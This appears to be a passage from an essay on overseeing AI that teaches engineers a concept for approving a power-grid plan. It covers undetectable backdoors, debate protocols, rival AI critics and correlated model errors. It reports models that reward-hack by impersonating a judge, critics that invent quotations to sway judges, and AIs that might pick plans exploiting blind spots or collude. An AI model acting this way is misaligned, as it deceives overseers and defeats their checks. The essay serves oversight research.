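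This works even if the adversary finds one mistake and repeats it thousands of times, because the repeated cases form a cluster on which another plausible rule gives different answers. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack with handwritten letters. A method that judges each letter separately can't detect the cluster.

The guarantee limits both the share of errors in the batch and the share of ordinary cases on which the learner abstains. For a class with a VC dimension of 9 and 10,000 cases of each kind, each share is at most about 16%. The guarantee does not limit how many of the adversary's cases remain undecided, and the learner may have to abstain on all of them if they are unlike anything in the examples.

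The limit on errors is less useful to the engineers because they have only one plan, and a method that is wrong on at most 16% of a large batch can still be wrong about that plan. The search for a second rule could help if the AI proposes many plans at once. A concept that fits all the records but predicts that half of the proposals will fail would be a strong reason to investigate what those plans have in common.

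A later paper, *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), studies abstention when cases arrive one at a time and an adversary inserts some of its own. The true answers always fit one rule in the class being learned, and the learner can abstain on inserted cases without penalty. If the class has a VC dimension of 1 and the learner knows the distribution of the ordinary cases, it can judge a stream of 10,000 cases with at most 32 mistakes and an average of at most two unnecessary abstentions.

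If it doesn't know the distribution, it has to accept many more mistakes or many more unnecessary abstentions. Balancing the two gives roughly 100 of each, ignoring constants. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, had already proved that a combined total of this order is unavoidable even for such a simple class. An independent record of ordinary configurations would therefore reduce unnecessary abstentions, but 32 mistakes are too many when a single one could bring down a grid.

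The harm from leaving the plan undecided depends on the condition of the present grid. If the grid works well, the engineers lose only the savings the plan would have brought, but if it is close to failing, refusing a good plan could cause a blackout. They should decide in advance what they will do if the concepts give conflicting results, because the pressure to approve the plan will be greatest once the AI has explained what they lose by waiting.

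### What no efficient test can find

The voting defence assumes unlimited computing time, and its exact version takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can alter some functions at a single input so that no efficient test can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing.

This rules out a fast checker that could reliably tell, for any program and any case, whether someone had altered the answer, even with access to the program's full code. The result matters to the engineers if the AI gives them software that calculates slack, because the software could follow the written definition on every test case but depart from it on the plan. They can avoid that risk by writing their own program from the definition or calculating the plan's slack by hand.

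Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can efficiently detect alterations to a function if its class is simple enough to learn efficiently. For decision trees, the check is faster still. A concept that fits on a page and that people can apply themselves is more likely to belong to such a class than a large neural network is. However, the engineers would still have to deal with a plan that the AI chose and exceptions that it left out.

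The proof also doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable alterations. ARC considers the exact construction unlikely to arise that way, but thinks something less precise could, since most trained networks are still very hard to interpret. ARC suggests using information about how the model was made. In the proof, the attacker relies on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily spot the altered input. The engineers could ask the AI's developers for records of how the AI arrived at the concept of slack, including earlier versions of the concept and the plans the AI was considering at the time. If the AI dropped a warning about fast controllers shortly after it settled on a plan that uses them, the engineers would know to check how the concept handles fast controllers.

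## Cross-checking against rival AI teachers

The developers' records can show that the AI dropped a warning about fast controllers only if the AI wrote that warning down. A second AI that understands the grid about as well could supply the missing warning.

The engineers can ask this rival teacher to teach its own concept for the same decision without seeing slack, or they can show it slack and ask it to name configurations where slack will fail. If the rival hasn't seen slack, it can't copy slack's omissions, but it may teach something that has no bearing on where slack fails. Asking it to find those failures is more direct, but it then starts from the first AI's way of describing configurations. The engineers can get both benefits by having the rival teach its own concept before they show it slack. People who haven't learned slack should take the rival's lessons, because anyone who already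 knows slack will tend to interpret the new concept in terms of it.

### One round on the grid

Suppose the second AI comes from another developer and teaches a new group of engineers a concept it calls "settling". A configuration settles if its controllers stabilize after a disturbance instead of continuing to amplify one another's corrections. Of the 1,023 configurations that the engineers can test, slack gives the wrong prediction for seven and settling gives the wrong prediction for four others.

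Both groups take the same random test of 100 cases. If they apply their concepts perfectly, there is about a one in three chance that neither group makes an error, and both will almost certainly score above 90%. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer either concept.

The two groups judge the plan separately. The group using slack predicts that it will survive and the group using settling predicts that it will fail, so one of the concepts must be wrong. The engineers ask the second AI for a configuration they can test, where the two concepts lead to different predictions. It names one with the seven dangerous features but without the three harmless ones. A small district could run this configuration for an hour with a backup supply ready. Both AIs confirm in writing that their concepts cover this case, and both groups write down their predictions. When the engineers run the configuration,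 the voltage swings grow until the district shuts down.

The prediction based on slack was wrong for a configuration very like the plan, so the engineers withhold approval. They still don't know that the prediction based on settling is right for the plan, but they no longer have a good reason to rely on slack there. If the district had kept running, the second AI's objection would have failed its own test, although the plan could still have had some other fault.

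This took one experiment. The engineers' own search was also quick, but only because they had guessed what form the exception might take. Here, the rival supplied both the missing concept and the counterexample. The engineers didn't have to trust the rival, because the answer came from the grid.

### Why competition should bring out the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers a decision maker who relies on verifiable information from parties with a stake in her decision. If she is strategically sophisticated and well informed, she may not need competition between them. She knows what a party could have reported and what it wants, so she can assume that whatever it withholds is unfavorable to it. Engineers who knew that the first AI had tested the controllers on a bench would suspect a failed test if it didn't report the result. But if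 they don't know that controllers matter, they won't notice that a report is missing.

Competition can make up for that ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose the second AI gains only if the engineers reject the plan. It then has a reason to report every fact against the plan, and the first AI has a reason to report every fact in favour of it, so the engineers don't need to know what to ask. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can also make up for ignorance when the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare, which is not the engineers' aim. In other cases, competition alone is generally not enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker, and in some settings she needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

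In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) let the parties choose which tests to run. This choice can affect how many unsafe plans the engineers approve, even when they reason correctly. For example, they might think a plan has a 40% chance of being safe and be willing to approve it if that rises to 80%. An AI that wants approval could propose a test that every safe plan passes, along with one unsafe plan in six. A pass then raises the chance of safety to exactly 80%, so the engineers approve half of all such plans, although only 40% are safe.

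A rival AI trying to get plans rejected would add a sharper test to expose the unsafe plans that passed, and the first AI couldn't take that information back. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, an outcome is unstable if any party would prefer a more informative one. The two parties in this example are directly opposed, so only full information is stable.

Their result requires that the parties start with no private knowledge and that each can choose any test, including one correlated with a competitor's, such as the same bench test repeated with an extra instrument. In the grid example, the first AI may already know where slack fails, and neither AI can run the most informative test, which is to carry out the plan itself.

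Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared a single sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two senders together revealed more than the single sender did.

But a second teacher can leave the engineers worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when a sender loses something by disclosing verifiable information, because each sender discloses less when it expects the others to disclose more. If finding a counterexample takes a lot of computing, each AI may leave the work to the other. The engineers can counter this by rewarding an AI for each counterexample it finds that the grid confirms.

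The engineers also depend on their teachers to explain what the evidence means. In *Strategic Interpretations*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen study persuasion by a sender who can influence how the receiver understands its messages. If the first AI has taught the engineers that voltage swings are harmless start-up noise, the second AI has to refute that interpretation before its evidence can persuade them.

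### From competition to debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar contest in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and the verdict is the reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to a software library. They end up disagreeing about whether the installed version of the library matches its documentation, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

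The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder problems this way than she could alone. The proof assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts that nobody can judge. Suppose the first AI argues that the plan is safe because each of 1,000 interactions between controllers is harmless. One interaction is harmful, but finding it would take more computing power than either AI has. The second AI may be sure that the argument is flawed and still lose because it can't locate the flaw. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

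Prover-estimator debate makes the second AI's task easier by only requiring it to assign each claim a probability. The first AI must then pick a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. If neither AI can locate the flaw, the first AI can't reliably make that argument, so it loses.

For example, the second AI might give each interaction a 99.9% chance of being harmless. If the interactions are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are harmless is only 37%, too low to approve the plan. But an honest AI defending a sound plan with the same kind of argument would also lose. At 99.99% per interaction, the overall chance would be 90%, so a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in each claim reverses the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest first AI only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend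 on such small changes. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

The protection against false arguments doesn't require stability. An honest second AI can win on average using about as much computation as its opponent. But because this guarantee only holds on average, it doesn't cover a plan that the AI picked, and neither do the guarantees for random tests and votes. The judge also has to answer the final, narrow question correctly.

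### How much debate helps actual judges

In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people. One group chose which of two statements was correct, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debates covered ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. This group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one. That group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

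The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve. The final percentages appear to represent 53 of 92 people after a debate and 39 of 80 after talking to a single AI. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in four. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate corrects some mistakes than that it works better than talking to a single AI.

In one version of the experiment, participants answered a different question on the same general topic after the debate. This is closer to the engineers' task of applying a concept from the test cases to the plan. Participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, so the improvement may be due to chance.

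These scores are low for a decision that could bring down a grid. About a quarter of participants who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were still wrong. When several people's judgments were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

The results for AI judges were inconsistent. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Compared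 with letting the solver argue its case alone, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. It mainly helped judges accept fewer wrong solutions. Critics gave them something specific to check, such as an input for which the program produced the wrong output, similar to the configuration the second AI named for the engineers. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but their result suggests that the engineers should spend their time checking a named case rather than listening to a longer debate.

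Rivalry may matter more when an AI is learning from the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model acting as judge and its verdicts serving as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. When the same model was also trained to act as a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. The engineers' first AI may have been trained in a similar way, without a critic.

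### When two teachers share a mistake

A second opinion is most useful when it fails in different places from the first. Suppose each teacher is wrong about the plan with probability $p$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. The chance that both are wrong is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 10%, the figures are as follows.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Both wrong, given that they agree |
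|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 13.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If the two teachers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second teacher is right in 45% of the cases where the first is wrong, compared with 90% if their errors are independent.

The engineers' position is worse if the first AI chose the plan because slack fails on it. The first AI is then certain to be wrong, and only the second one's 90% or 45% protects them. If the first AI can also predict what the second will teach, it can look for a plan on which both concepts fail, and one such plan is enough. The engineers can make this harder by choosing the rival at random from several candidates after the first AI has committed to slack and the plan.

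To measure how alike two models' mistakes are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The adjustment is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. If two equally accurate teachers give plain yes-or-no verdicts, $\kappa_p$ equals the correlation $\rho$ in the earlier formula, so the engineers could estimate $\rho$ from cases with known answers. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

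Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a larger set of models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

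*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides more recent evidence, though from a narrow field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

The 60% and 87% figures can't replace $\rho$ in the formula, because they describe which wrong answer models choose once they are wrong. On a yes-or-no verdict, two wrong teachers always agree. But the results on the legal questions suggest a better way to use several teachers. At least one model nearly always gave the correct answer, and voting often failed to select it. If 14 AIs approve the plan and one objects, the engineers should ask the objector for a case they can check.

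Testers should not rely on another AI's judgment to settle a dispute between AI teachers. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges and found that all nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a more accurate model from another company as 67% correct.

### How rivalry can fail

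If both AIs gain when the engineers approve the plan, neither has a reason to offer a counterexample. This could happen without any agreement between them, for instance if both developers trained their models on customer approval. Models may also coordinate. The engineers can give the second AI an opposing interest by rewarding it for counterexamples that the grid confirms, but they can't be sure that this reward outweighs the goals it learned in training. A rival that finds the errors planted in other concepts but reports none in slack is more reassuring than one that never finds any, although it could still be hiding errors in slack.

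Rewarding objections creates the opposite risk, that a dishonest rival will discredit a correct concept. Kenton and colleagues' critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely conceded and had learned to quibble about the wording of problems. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. Until the researchers limited the length of its critiques, it won almost every exchange by writing very long ones. Letting the solver reply made the weaker judge more reliable.

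The engineers have a better defence than the judge had, because they can require the rival to name a case and then check it. An invented flaw will not make a configuration fail. But if the rival names enough cases, one may fail by accident. Suppose 1% of sound configurations fail because of a faulty relay or some other accident. If the rival can name 50 cases, there is a 39% chance that at least one will fail this way and seem to refute slack. With only three cases, the chance is about 3%. So the engineers should limit the number of cases and repeat any test that produces a surprising failure.

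*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) proves that a decision maker can choose the winner of this kind of contest with very little error if the side that should win usually has many more moves available than the side that should lose. When the debaters have private information, doubling that ratio roughly halves the bound on the error. In the example, a rival attacking slack has seven genuine counterexamples, while a rival attacking a sound concept would have only accidental ones. If slack is wrong only about the plan, an honest rival has no counterexample either.

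In that situation, the AIs disagree about something that nobody can check. The same is true if every configuration that separates slack from settling is too dangerous to build. The engineers can still run smaller tests, such as the one with twenty controllers on a bench. If the AIs agree about every consequence that the engineers can observe, the engineers can judge the dispute only by the AIs' arguments, and the experiments with human judges give little reason to trust the outcome. The engineers should then treat the plan as undecided. A dishonest rival could use this rule to block a good plan with an untestable objection, so the engineers should decide in advance how specific an objection must be before it counts.

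Agreement between the AIs can also mislead the engineers. If both AIs learned about grids from the same outage records, they may both miss damage that no instrument recorded. Two teachers with different evidence provide better support than two that repeat the same reasoning, so the engineers should ask what each verdict rests on. They should also collect each AI's verdict before it sees the other's. Carro and colleagues put AI judges in panels of three copies of the same model and let them discuss a debate. Outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, though with three judges the change could be due to chance. A discussion between similar teachers could therefore remove the disagreement that would have warned the engineers.

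### Looking inside the teacher instead

Rival teachers provide evidence about the grid, but they don't show why the first AI taught slack. Open-model surgery, the untested proposal by Kim, Hewitt and colleagues to question an AI while altering its internal workings, might do so. The engineers would find the part of the AI's network that represents controller speed, change it, and ask again whether the plan is safe. If the AI's verdict changes even though its lessons mentioned only the lines, the lessons left out something it uses.

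This check doesn't require a second AI with different blind spots, and it could work even if no safe configuration separates the two concepts. But researchers would need access to the network and a reliable way to find what represents controller speed. The check would also miss any fault that the AI doesn't represent. An AI whose training merely favoured lessons that won approval might teach slack without representing the seven-feature exception at all. A rival AI could still find a configuration that collapses.

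The rival can also make the internal check easier. Researchers who don't know what the lessons left out would have to search the first AI's whole network, but once the rival has named fast controllers and heavy imports, they can look for those two. If changing the network's representation of either one changes the first AI's assessment of the plan, the engineers have a reason to distrust its lessons even before anyone can test the rival's objection on the grid.
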